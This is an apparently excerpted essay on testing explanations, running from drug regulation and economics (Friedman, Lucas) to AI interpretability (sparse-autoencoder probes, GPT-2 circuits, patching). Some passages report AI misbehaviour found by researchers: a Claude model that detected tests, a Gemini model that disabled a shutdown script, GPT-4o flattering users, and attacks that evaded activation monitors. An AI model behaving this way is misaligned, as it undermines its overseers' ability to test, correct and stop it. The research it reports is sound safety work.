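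On 27 October 2026 the FDA published a second draft, *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products*, which partly answers them. According to Akin's *FDA Focuses On Individualized Gene Therapy Development* (2026), a company would define in advance how much its product may vary. In most cases it could then add a new version after approval using laboratory tests alone, as long as the link between those tests and the effects in patients is well understood. If it isn't, the FDA expects clinical data. This is a reasonable rule for edits that differ by a few letters of DNA, but it depends on someone noticing when a version is less predictable than it looks.

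The most serious dispute is over whether the framework should extend to common diseases. Holly Fernandez Lynch and Steven Joffe support it for patients whose mutation is unique or nearly so. In their comment to the FDA, which Penn LDI's *Refining FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026) reproduces, they object to agency leaders' repeated statements that it could apply more widely, and warn against extending it in ways that lower the agency's standards. They also criticise the agency for announcing the policy in a journal article before formally inviting public comment.

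Makary and Prasad went further in February 2026, in a separate article about drugs in general. According to Arnold & Porter, they said the FDA would by default require one good trial with confirmatory evidence, which could include "mechanistic science", instead of the two trials it had generally expected. They reserved the right to ask for a second trial if a drug's mechanism was vague or if the first trial measured only a surrogate outcome. Both men have since left the agency. When a disease is common, a company has enough patients to run another trial, so relying on a mechanism instead is a choice to save time and money. The heart-rhythm drugs and torcetrapib had specific mechanisms, and it took large randomised trials to show that the drugs were killing patients.

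## The view that an explanation should be judged by its predictions and uses, as in economics

The American economist Milton Friedman defended theories with unbelievable mechanisms as long as their predictions came true. The heart-rhythm drugs were the opposite case, in which a believable mechanism led doctors to a false prediction. Friedman's *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) answered critics who called economic theory unrealistic for treating people as selfish calculators.

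### Billiard players and leaves

In the textbook theory, a firm expands until one more unit would cost as much to make as it would bring in. Economists who asked businessmen in the 1930s and 1940s how they set their prices rarely heard anything like this. Friedman thought such surveys were almost useless, and compared them to testing theories of long life by asking people in their eighties how they had managed it. (Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment later gave him some support.)

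Friedman's best-known example is an expert billiard player. We can predict the player's shots well by assuming he knows the formulas for the paths of the balls, judges every angle exactly and calculates instantly. No player does this, but a player must somehow reach much the same result to be an expert. Similarly, Friedman thought that firms act roughly as if they maximised profits, because competition tends to put those that don't out of business.

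Friedman also used the example of leaves on a tree. If each leaf moved instantly to wherever it would get the most sunlight, given where its neighbours were, leaves in the northern hemisphere would be denser on the south side of a tree, unless something shaded that side. This prediction is roughly correct, although leaves neither calculate nor move about. Friedman preferred the botanists' account, in which sunlight makes leaves grow, because it applied to many other things and had passed more tests that it could have failed. He denied that he preferred it for its realism.

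Mises Wire objects that Friedman's view makes truth irrelevant. Chemists once believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, and on Friedman's view the theory's only fault would be that its predictions weren't accurate enough. Friedman could accept this and still set a demanding standard. *Milton Friedman’s Methodology Essay* (Conjectures and Refutations, 2020) quotes a passage in which he wanted economics to predict correctly "the consequences of any change in circumstances", so predicting well only while circumstances stay the same isn't enough.

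### A relation that fails when policy relies on it

After the Second World War, economists noticed that inflation tended to be high when unemployment was low and output high. They built this relation, the Phillips curve, into large statistical models of the economy. The models forecast well a few months ahead, and economists also used them to work out what a government would gain by accepting higher inflation permanently. Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that the models' success at forecasting was no evidence that they could predict the effects of such a policy.

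He imagined a seller who sees the price of his goods rise by more than he expected. Customers may want more of these particular goods, in which case he should produce more. Or all prices may be rising, in which case he gains nothing. He can't tell which, so he assumes a bit of both. Adding up all sellers gives

output above its trend = θβ × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

where β measures how strongly sellers respond to a real rise in their own price, and θ is the share of a surprise that they attribute to their own market.

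Suppose θ = 0.5, β = 1, and people have got used to inflation of 2%. An economist who plots the data from those years will find that output above trend is 1 less than half of inflation, and the line will fit perfectly. The government then decides to raise inflation to 6%.

| | Inflation | Expected inflation | Output forecast from the line | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy, slack year | 0% | 2% | −1% | −1% |
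| Old policy, busy year | 4% | 2% | +1% | +1% |
| New policy, first year | 6% | 2% | +2% | +2% |
| New policy, later years | 6% | 6% | +2% | 0% |
| Old policy restored, first year | 2% | 6% | 0% | −2% |

In its first year the policy looks like a success. Once people expect 6% inflation, the extra output disappears and only the inflation is left. Bringing inflation back to 2% then causes a recession that the line doesn't predict.

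The slope can also change. In Lucas's model, θ = τ²/(σ² + τ²), where τ² is the variance of prices in single markets and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expect. If the two are equal, θ is 0.5. If an erratic policy triples σ², θ falls to 0.25 because sellers attribute most price surprises to general inflation, and even an unexpected rise in inflation has half its former effect.

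American inflation rose from about 5.5% in 1969 to about 9% in 1975, while unemployment rose from 3.5% to 8.5%. Many people thought this confirmed Lucas's argument, though Keynesian economists blamed it mostly on other causes, such as the price of oil.

A temporary tax credit shows that the standard method can also underestimate a policy. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how much firms invest when the government lets them deduct part of the cost of new machines from their tax, and had assumed that firms expect the credit to last. But governments often use such credits to get through a slump, so firms hurry to buy while they can. In Lucas's model, the extra capital that firms want when a credit appears is proportional to

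1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)

Here r is the yearly cost of capital, δ is the yearly rate at which machines wear out, p is the probability that a credit now on offer will continue next year, and q is the probability that one not on offer will appear. Lucas used r = 0.14 and δ = 0.15. For an unexpected permanent credit, p = 1 and q = 0, which gives 0.29. For a credit that lasts one year and returns after five years on average, p = 0 and q = 0.2, which gives 1.31, or about 4.5 times as much. Lucas warned that the real ratio was probably somewhat smaller because he assumed that firms adjust fully within a year.

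Forecasters had unintentionally hidden this kind of problem. They often refitted their equations, and if recent forecasts had all been too high, they lowered the next ones by the average error. These corrections keep short-term forecasts accurate even when the underlying relation is drifting. A good forecasting record is therefore about equally likely whether the relation will survive a new policy or collapse under it, so the record is weak evidence either way (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

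All of this is consistent with Friedman's standard, and he had argued in 1968 that the trade-off between inflation and unemployment would not last. But it does mean that his standard had to require correct predictions about the effects of "any change in circumstances".

### Two responses

Lucas wanted economists to estimate how people's behaviour depends on the policy they face, but thought this was possible only for policies that people understand. This led to structural models, which describe what people want, such as how they weigh leisure against income, and what limits them, and then calculate what they would do under each policy. Economists hope that a new tax changes people's choices but not their tastes, so that tastes estimated under one policy can be used to predict choices under another. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* took a halfway approach,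 keeping the existing models but letting the expectations in them adjust to each policy.

These parameters may not be as unaffected by policy as their name implies. In *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, Grossman reports an argument that Lucas's own strategy fails under his critique. Someone who simulates a new policy usually treats it as a complete surprise that everyone then expects to last forever, but sensible people would have allowed for a change of policy all along. In 2003, Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer also tested models of monetary policy and found that some that assume forward-looking, rational people were less stable over time than older models that don't.

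Other economists stopped modelling people's aims and looked for experiments, or for circumstances that resemble them. Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke defended this design-based work in a 2010 article on what they called the credibility revolution. One of their examples was an Israeli rule, based on the medieval scholar Maimonides, that no class may have more than 40 pupils. A school with 40 pupils in a year group can teach them in one class, but a school with 41 must split them into two classes of about 20. Families at the two schools are much alike, so a difference in test scores probably comes from class size. Anyone can look for flaws in this argument, for instance with placebo tests, which apply the method where no effect should exist. In 1986, Robert LaLonde had compared standard statistical estimates with the results of a randomised trial and found that many of them did not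 match.

The usual objection is that this work answers narrower questions. An authority deciding whether two companies may merge wants to know how the merger would affect prices, and there may be no similar past event to study. Aviv Nevo and Michael Whinston made this point in reply to Angrist and Pischke, and argued that such cases require a model. Angrist and Pischke accepted that every estimate comes from a particular time and place, but thought that a general picture emerges as studies accumulate.

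The Israeli rule shows that this can be difficult. Angrist and Victor Lavy found in 1999 that smaller classes raised test scores. Twenty years later, they and two colleagues repeated the analysis with larger samples from 2002 to 2011 and found no effect. The first result may have been chance, or something about Israeli schools may have changed. The design alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

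### Do structural models predict?

Structural modellers claim to predict the effects of changes that haven't happened yet, so others can check the predictions once the changes occur. In an early success, before San Francisco's BART railway opened in the 1970s, Daniel McFadden and his colleagues asked commuters how they travelled, estimated how much they minded cost and delay, and predicted that 6.3% of commuting trips would use the new line. The actual figure was 6.2%, while the official forecast had been 15%. McFadden later admitted that they had been lucky to get so close.

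Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin (2006) ran a more deliberate test. In the late 1990s the Mexican government began paying poor rural families to keep their children in school, and randomly chose which of about 500 villages would get the money first. Todd and Wolpin built a model of how parents decide whether a child goes to school or to work, and estimated it using only data from families not yet receiving the subsidy.

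Todd and Wolpin used a model to predict the effects of a school subsidy from data on families who didn't receive it. Children in some villages could earn more than in others, and parents who send a child to school give up those earnings. If parents respond to a peso of subsidy as they do to a peso of lost wages, the differences in wages show how they will respond to the subsidy. The predicted effects on schooling roughly matched those in the experiment. Todd and Wolpin then used the model to look for a better subsidy, which the experiment couldn't do. They found that a different schedule of payments would have raised schooling by more at about the same cost.

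This was a fairly severe test, since parents might well have treated a government grant differently from a child's wages. But early results of the experiment were already public when Todd and Wolpin did their work, so readers have to trust that the results didn't influence the model.

Craig Peters (2006) had less success when he used standard merger models to predict how airline fares would change after several American mergers in the 1980s. The predictions were generally inaccurate, and much of the error came from wrong assumptions about how airlines compete.

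The structural models that central banks use have a mixed record. In 2010 Rochelle Edge and Refet Gürkaynak tested a leading one, built by Frank Smets and Raf Wouters, using only the data available when each forecast would have been made. It forecast inflation and growth very poorly, as did statistical models and the Federal Reserve's staff.

Edge and Gürkaynak didn't conclude that the model was wrong. A good thermostat keeps a room at the same temperature however cold it is outside, so the outdoor temperature is almost useless for predicting the indoor one. Similarly, a central bank that reacts well to every threat of inflation removes most of the movements in inflation that anyone could have forecast. The model implied that inflation would be hard to predict in such a period, but many false models would imply the same, so forecasting in those calm years was a weak test for all of them.

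Michael Cai and colleagues (2019) found that the New York Fed's model forecast the slow recovery after 2008 about as well as private forecasters did, and forecast growth somewhat better than the Fed's policymakers. In 2021, however, the Bank of England expected only a brief rise in inflation, which reached 11.1% in October 2022. Ben Bernanke's 2024 review for the Bank found that other forecasters had done badly too, since few people foresaw the war in Ukraine and its effect on energy prices, but it also criticised the Bank's main model.

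Perhaps the most damaging result comes from Daniel McDonald and Cosma Shalizi (2022), who gave the Smets–Wouters model data with the labels swapped, for example hours worked in place of inflation. The fit was often only slightly worse, and in a large share of cases it improved. If the model fits about as well when hours worked are substituted for inflation, its fit is very little evidence that it describes how people set prices.

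### What a theory captures and what it rules out

Edge and Gürkaynak's problem was that a large forecast error can mean a bad theory or an unpredictable subject. Drew Fudenberg, Jon Kleinberg, Annie Liang and Sendhil Mullainathan (2022) proposed a measure that separates the two. They call it completeness:

completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error)

The naive error is the error of a simple guess, such as predicting the average for everybody. The lowest achievable error is the error of the best possible prediction from the same information, which can be estimated with very large samples or machine learning. Suppose the naive error is 100, the lowest achievable error is 20, and a theory's error is 40. The theory removes 60 of the 80 points of error that could be removed, so it is 75% complete, although its error is still twice the minimum.

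In one of their tests, people said what guaranteed sum they would accept in place of a lottery ticket. Prospect theory, which predicts the answers from people's tendency to overweight small probabilities and dislike losses, captured about 95% of the predictable variation. Theories of how people make up "random" sequences of coin flips captured only a small part of the predictable variation in those sequences.

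A high score is less impressive if the theory could have fitted anything, so Fudenberg, Wayne Gao and Liang added a measure of restrictiveness. They generate many sets of made-up behaviour, fit the theory to each, and divide its average error by the naive error. A theory scores 0 if it fits all the made-up data perfectly, and so rules out nothing, and 1 if it does no better than the naive guess. Popper had treated whether a theory rules anything out as a yes-or-no question. This measure makes it a matter of degree, though the score depends on which made-up behaviours one considers possible. Prospect theory turned out to be quite flexible despite its few adjustable parameters, so some of its 95% reflects an ability to fit behaviour that nobody shows.

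### Sparse autoencoders put to work

Interpretability researchers had reason to turn to Friedman's standard because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a sparse autoencoder against. Google DeepMind's interpretability team instead tested whether sparse autoencoders could do a practical job better than simpler tools, and in March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that the autoencoders couldn't.

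The task was to detect harmful requests, including those disguised with a jailbreak, which is wording that gets a model to ignore its safety training. The team trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. An ordinary probe can use all the information in the network's activations, so the team expected it to rely on accidental cues that would fail on new prompts. A detector limited to a few of the autoencoder's features should have been more likely to rely on the concept of harm itself, and so to work better on them.

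The ordinary probe instead did better than the autoencoder features. The team scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. The probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on new ones. No single autoencoder feature could fit the training prompts well. About twenty features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on new prompts. Retraining the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap.

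In another test, the team trained a probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of on the activations themselves. This lowered the score by 0.0018 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on new ones, about 27 times as much. Anyone who tested only familiar prompts would have thought the reconstruction lost almost nothing.

Autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in their data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions. The team fixed this before the main comparison, which probably helped the ordinary probe too. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found such flaws with simpler methods. They also compared detectors when data were scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or different from the training data, and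 found no consistent advantage for autoencoders. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results repeatedly "tricked" the team, and that the advantage disappeared once they tried harder to find a good simple method to compare with.

These results are evidence about whether an explanation is useful, but only weak evidence about whether it is true. Smith and Rajamanoharan's team pointed out that a model may not represent "harmful intent" as a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect list of the model's features would do badly at this task. Tests on artificial data with known features give more direct evidence. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that three of four leading types of sparse autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the features in such data.

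### The pragmatic turn

The DeepMind team, which Neel Nanda leads, cut back its work on autoencoders. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda and his colleagues announced a broader change. They had stopped aiming for a complete account of how a network works. Instead, they would try the simplest methods first and give each project a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that indicates progress towards making future AI safe.

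Some researchers had spent much of 2024 reducing the error with which autoencoders reconstruct activations. They couldn't say what a smaller error was good for, and they saw no sign that the error would ever disappear. Meanwhile, the models had begun to do things worth explaining, but interventions were hard to interpret because a network often compensates when someone removes a part.

Their main example was Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in 2025. The model never misbehaved in Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it had become good at detecting when it was being tested. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the model's activations linked to this awareness and subtracted it. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. The team had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did no better.

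Even this result needed interpretation. The direction might also have contained something that causes misbehaviour, in which case the 8% would be weak evidence about the original model. Nanda's team mentions this possibility and thinks it unlikely, but the method's usefulness depends on their being right, because if the awareness explanation is false, the audit measured its own side effects.

The pragmatists are less indifferent to truth than Friedman sounded. They count a falsifiable prediction from an explanation as a proxy task. For example, when Google's Gemini model disabled a script that would have shut it down, they read its written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about whether to prioritize finishing its task or allowing the shutdown. When they told it plainly that shutdown took priority, it always complied. They also warn that a proxy can mislead. A lie detector that catches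 only models that write "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss every model that lies without writing down its intent.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argued that researchers were making steady progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits, and that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what has gone wrong. A reader objected that no human could hold that much detail in mind.

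Full understanding of large language models still seems far away. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety, published *AlgZoo*, a set of tiny networks, as a challenge. These networks have between 8 and 1,408 adjustable numbers, while large language models have billions. The largest network that the researchers thought they more or less fully understood had 32, and they had failed on one with 432. ARC still favours seeking full understanding, and says in *AlgZoo* that ambitious researchers have spent too much effort on partly understanding enormous models and too little on fully understanding slightly complicated ones.

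Another complaint is that the pragmatic standard could discourage useful research. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that a method can teach us something about a model without beating simple methods at a safety task, and that such work will disappear if only better scores count as progress. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader asked how Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Others replied that most progress comes in small steps. Both sides are probably right about some research, and Nanda's team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity.

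Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, accepts the pragmatists' complaint even though he likes the field. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or a feature to find or fix the problem. Potts could not name a case where interpretability had made AI safer, but he wanted deeper theory as well as more practical results.

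### Must a useful explanation be true?

The philosopher Daniel Hausman compared Friedman to someone who buys a used car after a test drive and refuses to look under the bonnet because they think only the driving matters. This would be reasonable if the test drive covered every road and every kind of weather, but it never does, and looking at the engine helps the buyer guess how the car will run next winter.

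Friedman's example of the leaves shows the same thing. Suppose someone builds a wall on the south side of a fully grown tree. Under the "as if" theory, leaves behave as if they moved to the sunniest free place, so they should be on the other side by evening. A botanist who knows that leaves grow where there is light would expect them to stay where they are and the tree to change shape over several seasons. The two accounts agree only while the tree's surroundings stay the same. Friedman could answer that every theory needs a statement of where it applies, but the botanist can work out in advance where the "as if" theory applies, while someone with only that theory has to wait for it to fail.

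So a false explanation may be good enough for someone whose conditions won't change, and the disagreement is about people whose conditions might. Comparing forecasts from the explanation and from the best purely predictive model, both recorded before the conditions change, would settle a particular case. Isaiah Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues did something similar with lotteries. Machine-learning methods beat economic theories, including prospect theory, when both were fitted and tested on the same kind of data, but the economic theories did better on data from other experiments. The theories had apparently captured something that stayed the same from one group of people to another, even if nobody calculates the way they assume.

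In DeepMind's comparison, by contrast, the ordinary probe generalized to new jailbreaks better than the supposedly more meaningful features did. But those jailbreaks were written without knowledge of the probe. Lucas's concern was that people respond to the policy itself, and attackers can likewise respond to a probe. In 2024 Luke Bailey and colleagues searched for inputs that could evade both a model's safety training and a probe monitoring its activations. The share of harmful cases that the probe caught often fell from 100% to zero, while the attacks still succeeded about 90% of the time. A score of 0.999 on new jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector will work once people know it is there. A claim to have found the model's real representation of harm should also have to pass a test against attackers who know about the detector.

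## The view that intervening on a mechanism tests its explanation, as in neural networks

Hausman's car buyer looks under the bonnet to guess how the engine will run next winter, but a mechanic can learn more by disconnecting a part and seeing what changes. The philosopher James Woodward built a theory of explanation on this idea in *Making Things Happen* (2003). In his view, an explanation should show how the outcome would have differed if its causes had been different. A falling barometer lets us predict a storm but doesn't explain it, because pushing the needle down by hand won't cause a storm.

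Woodward's ideal intervention changes one factor and affects the outcome only through that factor. The drug torcetrapib was a poor intervention by this standard because it raised blood pressure as well as HDL cholesterol. Researchers who study neural networks have fewer such problems because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, they can change any part of a network as precisely as they like. The researchers still have to choose which interventions to make and interpret the results.

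### One sentence in GPT-2

The best-studied example is how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, predicts "Mary" as the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Wang, Variengien and colleagues investigated this in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). Researchers still use the task as a benchmark, for instance in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

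A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit. The team subtracted the wrong name's logit from the right name's. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences of this kind, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" e^3.56 ≈ 35 times as probable as "John". The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

A simple procedure gives the right answer: find all the names so far, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Picking any name other than the last one mentioned also works. Both procedures output "Mary" here, so the model's answers to such sentences can't show which one it uses, if it uses either.

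### Removing and replacing parts

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which are components that copy information from earlier words to later ones. The simplest way to test whether a head matters is to switch it off, which is called ablation. Researchers can set the head's output to zero, but the rest of the network may never have received a zero from that head, so any drop in performance may come from the unfamiliar value rather than the missing information. Wang and colleagues instead used the head's average output over sentences with three different names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". This average preserves information about the grammar but removes information about which name is repeated.

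Activation patching replaces the activity of one part of a model with that part's activity from another run. Suppose a researcher runs the model on "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is John, and records what one head produces. The researcher then runs the model on the original sentence, with the recorded activity inserted at that head. If the model becomes more likely to answer "John", the head carries some of the information that distinguishes the two sentences.

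Wang and colleagues developed a finer version, path patching, which changes what a head sends along one route without changing its other effects. They started at the output and worked backwards, looking at each step for heads that affected those they had already found. In the circuit they found, some heads detect that the second "John" repeats an earlier word. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it turns the attention of three "name mover" heads away from John. The name movers then copy the remaining name, Mary. The full circuit, including several supporting groups, has 26 heads.

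The team also checked that the name movers copy names. Given the internal representation of a name, each of them put that name among its five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When the team ablated every head outside the circuit, the logit difference stayed at 87% of its normal value. But they left the layers of ordinary neurons in place, and the model can't do the task at all without the layers after the first. The 87% therefore depends on these layers, which nobody had explained, as well as on the circuit's 26 heads.

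The circuit also led to a prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting repetition, repeating both names should cause errors. When an extra sentence in the middle mentioned Mary again, for instance by saying that she had a good day, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length didn't cause the errors. The rival procedure of avoiding the last name mentioned would have given the right answer in both versions, so this result counts against it. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

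### Swapping what a part is supposed to represent

Ablation and patching show that a part of a network affects its output, but a claim about what the part represents needs a more specific test. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes one such test, the interchange intervention. Researchers write the explanation as a small program and match each variable in it to some part of the network. They run both on a source input and record the value of one variable and the activity of the matching part. Then they run both on a different input, called the base, inserting the recorded value into the program and the recorded activity into the network. If the explanation is right, the program and the network should give the same answer.

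Suppose the program has a variable for whether the repeated name comes first or second in the opening clause. In the base sentence, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it comes second. In the source sentence, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", it comes first. If the variable is set to "first" while the program processes the base sentence, the program avoids the first name, "Mary", and answers "John". The network should also answer "John" when the matching activity from the source sentence is inserted. This is a risky prediction because the right answer to both unaltered sentences is "Mary".

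Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network and the program agree:

accuracy = swaps with the same output / all swaps tried

Geiger and colleagues give a toy network small enough to check by hand. It receives two inputs, x and y, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and should answer "true" only if both are true. It has two internal units:

A = 0.45x + 0.05y

B = 0.05x + 0.50y

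The network answers "true" if A + B is more than 1.

| Input (x, y) | A | B | A + B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.05 | true |
| 1, 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | false |
| 0, 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 | false |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |

All four outputs are right. A natural explanation is that A stores x, B stores y, and the network checks that both are true. We can test the claim about A with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source. The program gets x = 1 from the source and y = 1 from the base, so it outputs "true", but the network gets A = 0.45 and B = 0.50, which add to 0.95, so it outputs "false".

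For each unit, three of the 16 ordered pairs of inputs produce a mismatch, so the accuracy across both units is 26/32, or 81.25%. But a network that always output "false" would score 75%, because the program outputs "true" in only 8 of the 32 swaps. In those eight swaps, the toy network's output matches the program's only twice.

The score also depends on which swaps researchers choose. A researcher who happened to try only the other 24 would report 100%. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the theory does not specify which interventions to evaluate. The theory also does not specify which variables match which parts. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that researchers could miss a real structure by testing the wrong matches.

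*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) holds that we are "licensed" to call a program a faithful interpretation of a network if the program's causal workings match the network's under a particular alignment. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) present the theory behind this method as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability in their journal article *Causal Abstraction*. But *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) acknowledges that perfect agreement is unlikely in networks trained on complex tasks, so researchers report a percentage of agreement. *PLOT* (2026) still uses this measure, computed over whichever pairs the researchers evaluate. The percentage means little until someone compares it with the score of a bad explanation.

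### Scrubbing away everything that shouldn't matter

An explanation also implies that many things in the network don't matter. In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a procedure for testing all of those implications at once. Several researchers at Redwood, an AI safety non-profit, had also worked on the Mary and John circuit.

Suppose that, under some explanation, certain heads signal only whether the repeated name came first or second. Then their activity on the original sentence should be interchangeable with their activity on "When Susan and Paul went to the office, Paul handed a pen to", where the repeated name also came second. The procedure picks such a sentence at random and swaps in the heads' activity from it. It does the same for every part included in the explanation, working back from the output to the input, and gives every other part its activity from a random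 sentence. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before. Using real activity from another input also avoids the strange values that come from replacing activity with zeros or averages.

Redwood tried this on a small network that checks whether brackets balance. The explanation was that some heads check whether there are as many closing brackets as opening ones, and another checks that no bracket closes before it has opened. On a scale where 100% is normal performance and 0% is performance with shuffled labels, two partial versions of the explanation scored 88% and 84%. The full version, which was more specific and so allowed more swaps, scored 72%. A simple explanation of how another small network continues repeated sequences scored only 35%, but this rose to 86% after the team revised the explanation to let information flow along extra routes. A revision made in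 response to a low score should also be tested on fresh data, as Cronbach and Meehl required of psychologists.

A bad explanation can still get a good score. Swaps can't separate two properties that always occur together in the data. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, a feature that responds to men would pass as one that responds to doctors. Leaving something out of an explanation can even raise its score. GPT-2 has heads that make the right name less likely, and an explanation that ignores them may seem to account for more of the model's performance than it does. This may be why a cruder circuit that Wang and colleagues built for comparison, without those heads, missed the model's normal logit difference by 0.1, while the full circuit missed it by 0.46.

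The method didn't catch on widely. In later comments on the post, Buck Shlegeris, who had worked on both projects, called its results on the Mary and John task "mediocre". He thought other researchers had neglected the method partly because it showed that their explanations were bad. Another commenter replied that it had confirmed several explanations of tiny networks. A few months after publication, one author admitted not knowing what a score like 50% means. It might come from an explanation that is mostly right but missing a few details, or from one that is wrong about something essential.

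### A circuit study of a larger model

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a commercial model. They trained a substitute for the model's layers of neurons, using features that are easier for people to label than neurons, and graphed how these features influence each other. They then tested the graphs by intervening in the original model.

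The team prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggested that the model first activates features for Texas and then uses them to reach Austin. When the team suppressed the Texas features and inserted features for California, the model output "Sacramento". The explanation that the model had memorised a link from Dallas to Austin wouldn't have predicted this result.

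The team reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. There was no fixed criterion for "satisfying", so that share depends on their judgement. It isn't comparable with the 87% for GPT-2, which measures how much of one behaviour remains when researchers remove the rest of the heads. The team presented mainly successes, and said that even these captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

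### When other parts compensate

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They had expected the model to fail, since these heads produced the answer. Eight other heads, which the team called backup name movers, contributed more to the answer after the ablation. Someone who had run only this experiment would probably have concluded that the name movers were unimportant.

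Researchers call this self-repair. The team guessed that it came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But in 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a language model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

To look for backups they had missed, Wang and colleagues removed the same set of heads K from the circuit C and from the full model M, and compared the average logit differences F that remained:

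incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, this score should be close to zero for any choice of K. It was small when K was a random set of heads or a whole group such as the name movers. But a search for the worst set of heads found one that raised the score to 3.09, almost as much as the model's normal logit difference. The model could still do the task without those heads, using components that the circuit didn't include. More than one circuit may produce the same behaviour, which raises the question of identifiability. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns criteria like these into formal statistical tests.

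### Songbirds that recover

Interventions can also make a part look more important than it is. In 2015, Timothy Otchy and colleagues temporarily silenced a brain region called Nif in adult male zebra finches, which severely disrupted their courtship songs. But when the team permanently destroyed the same region, the songs recovered within days. The birds could therefore produce the song without Nif, although the temporary silencing had suggested that they needed it.

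Nif sends signals to HVC, a region that controls song. Suddenly losing those signals disrupted HVC, but once it had adjusted, it could control song without them. The same team found a similar pattern in rats, which lost a learned skill when the researchers temporarily silenced their motor cortex but regained the skill after permanent damage to that region.

A trained network doesn't adjust its weights after an ablation, so it can't recover over several days as a finch does. But removing a part also changes activity in the rest of the network within the same run, which can hide an effect or create one. An ablation therefore shows how the network works without the part, which may differ from what the part contributes when it is there.

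### A direction that the network doesn't normally use

Features are usually directions rather than whole components, so researchers also patch single directions. They often find these with an automated search for the direction that most changes the answer in the intended way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a search can find a direction the network doesn't normally use.

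The smallest example has one input, x, three internal units and one output. The network copies x into the first and third units and leaves the second at zero. Its output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the first unit has no effect on the output. For x = 1, the units are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1.

We can now patch from an input of 5, whose units are (5, 0, 5), along the direction that treats the first two units equally. Patching sets the sum of those units to 5, as in the other run, and leaves their difference at 1. The units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network now behaves as if its input had been 5, although the patch didn't change the third unit, which normally carries the input to the output. Instead, the patch took part of the difference between the inputs from the first unit, which doesn't affect the output, and moved it into the second, which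 is normally zero.

The team found something similar in GPT-2 with the sentence about Mary and John. Wang and colleagues had given no significant role to a layer of neurons between the heads that pass on the position of the repeated name and the heads that use it. The team searched this layer and found a direction that cut the logit difference by 46.7% when patched. Patching the entire layer instead made the model slightly more confident in the right answer. When the team removed the part of the direction that the rest of the network can't read, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

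Another direction passed the same checks. It was in the main stream of information that the model's layers read from and write to, just before the name movers. Patching it reversed the preference on average and made the model choose the wrong name 74.8% of the time. Removing the part of the direction that the layers directly after it can't read hardly weakened the effect.

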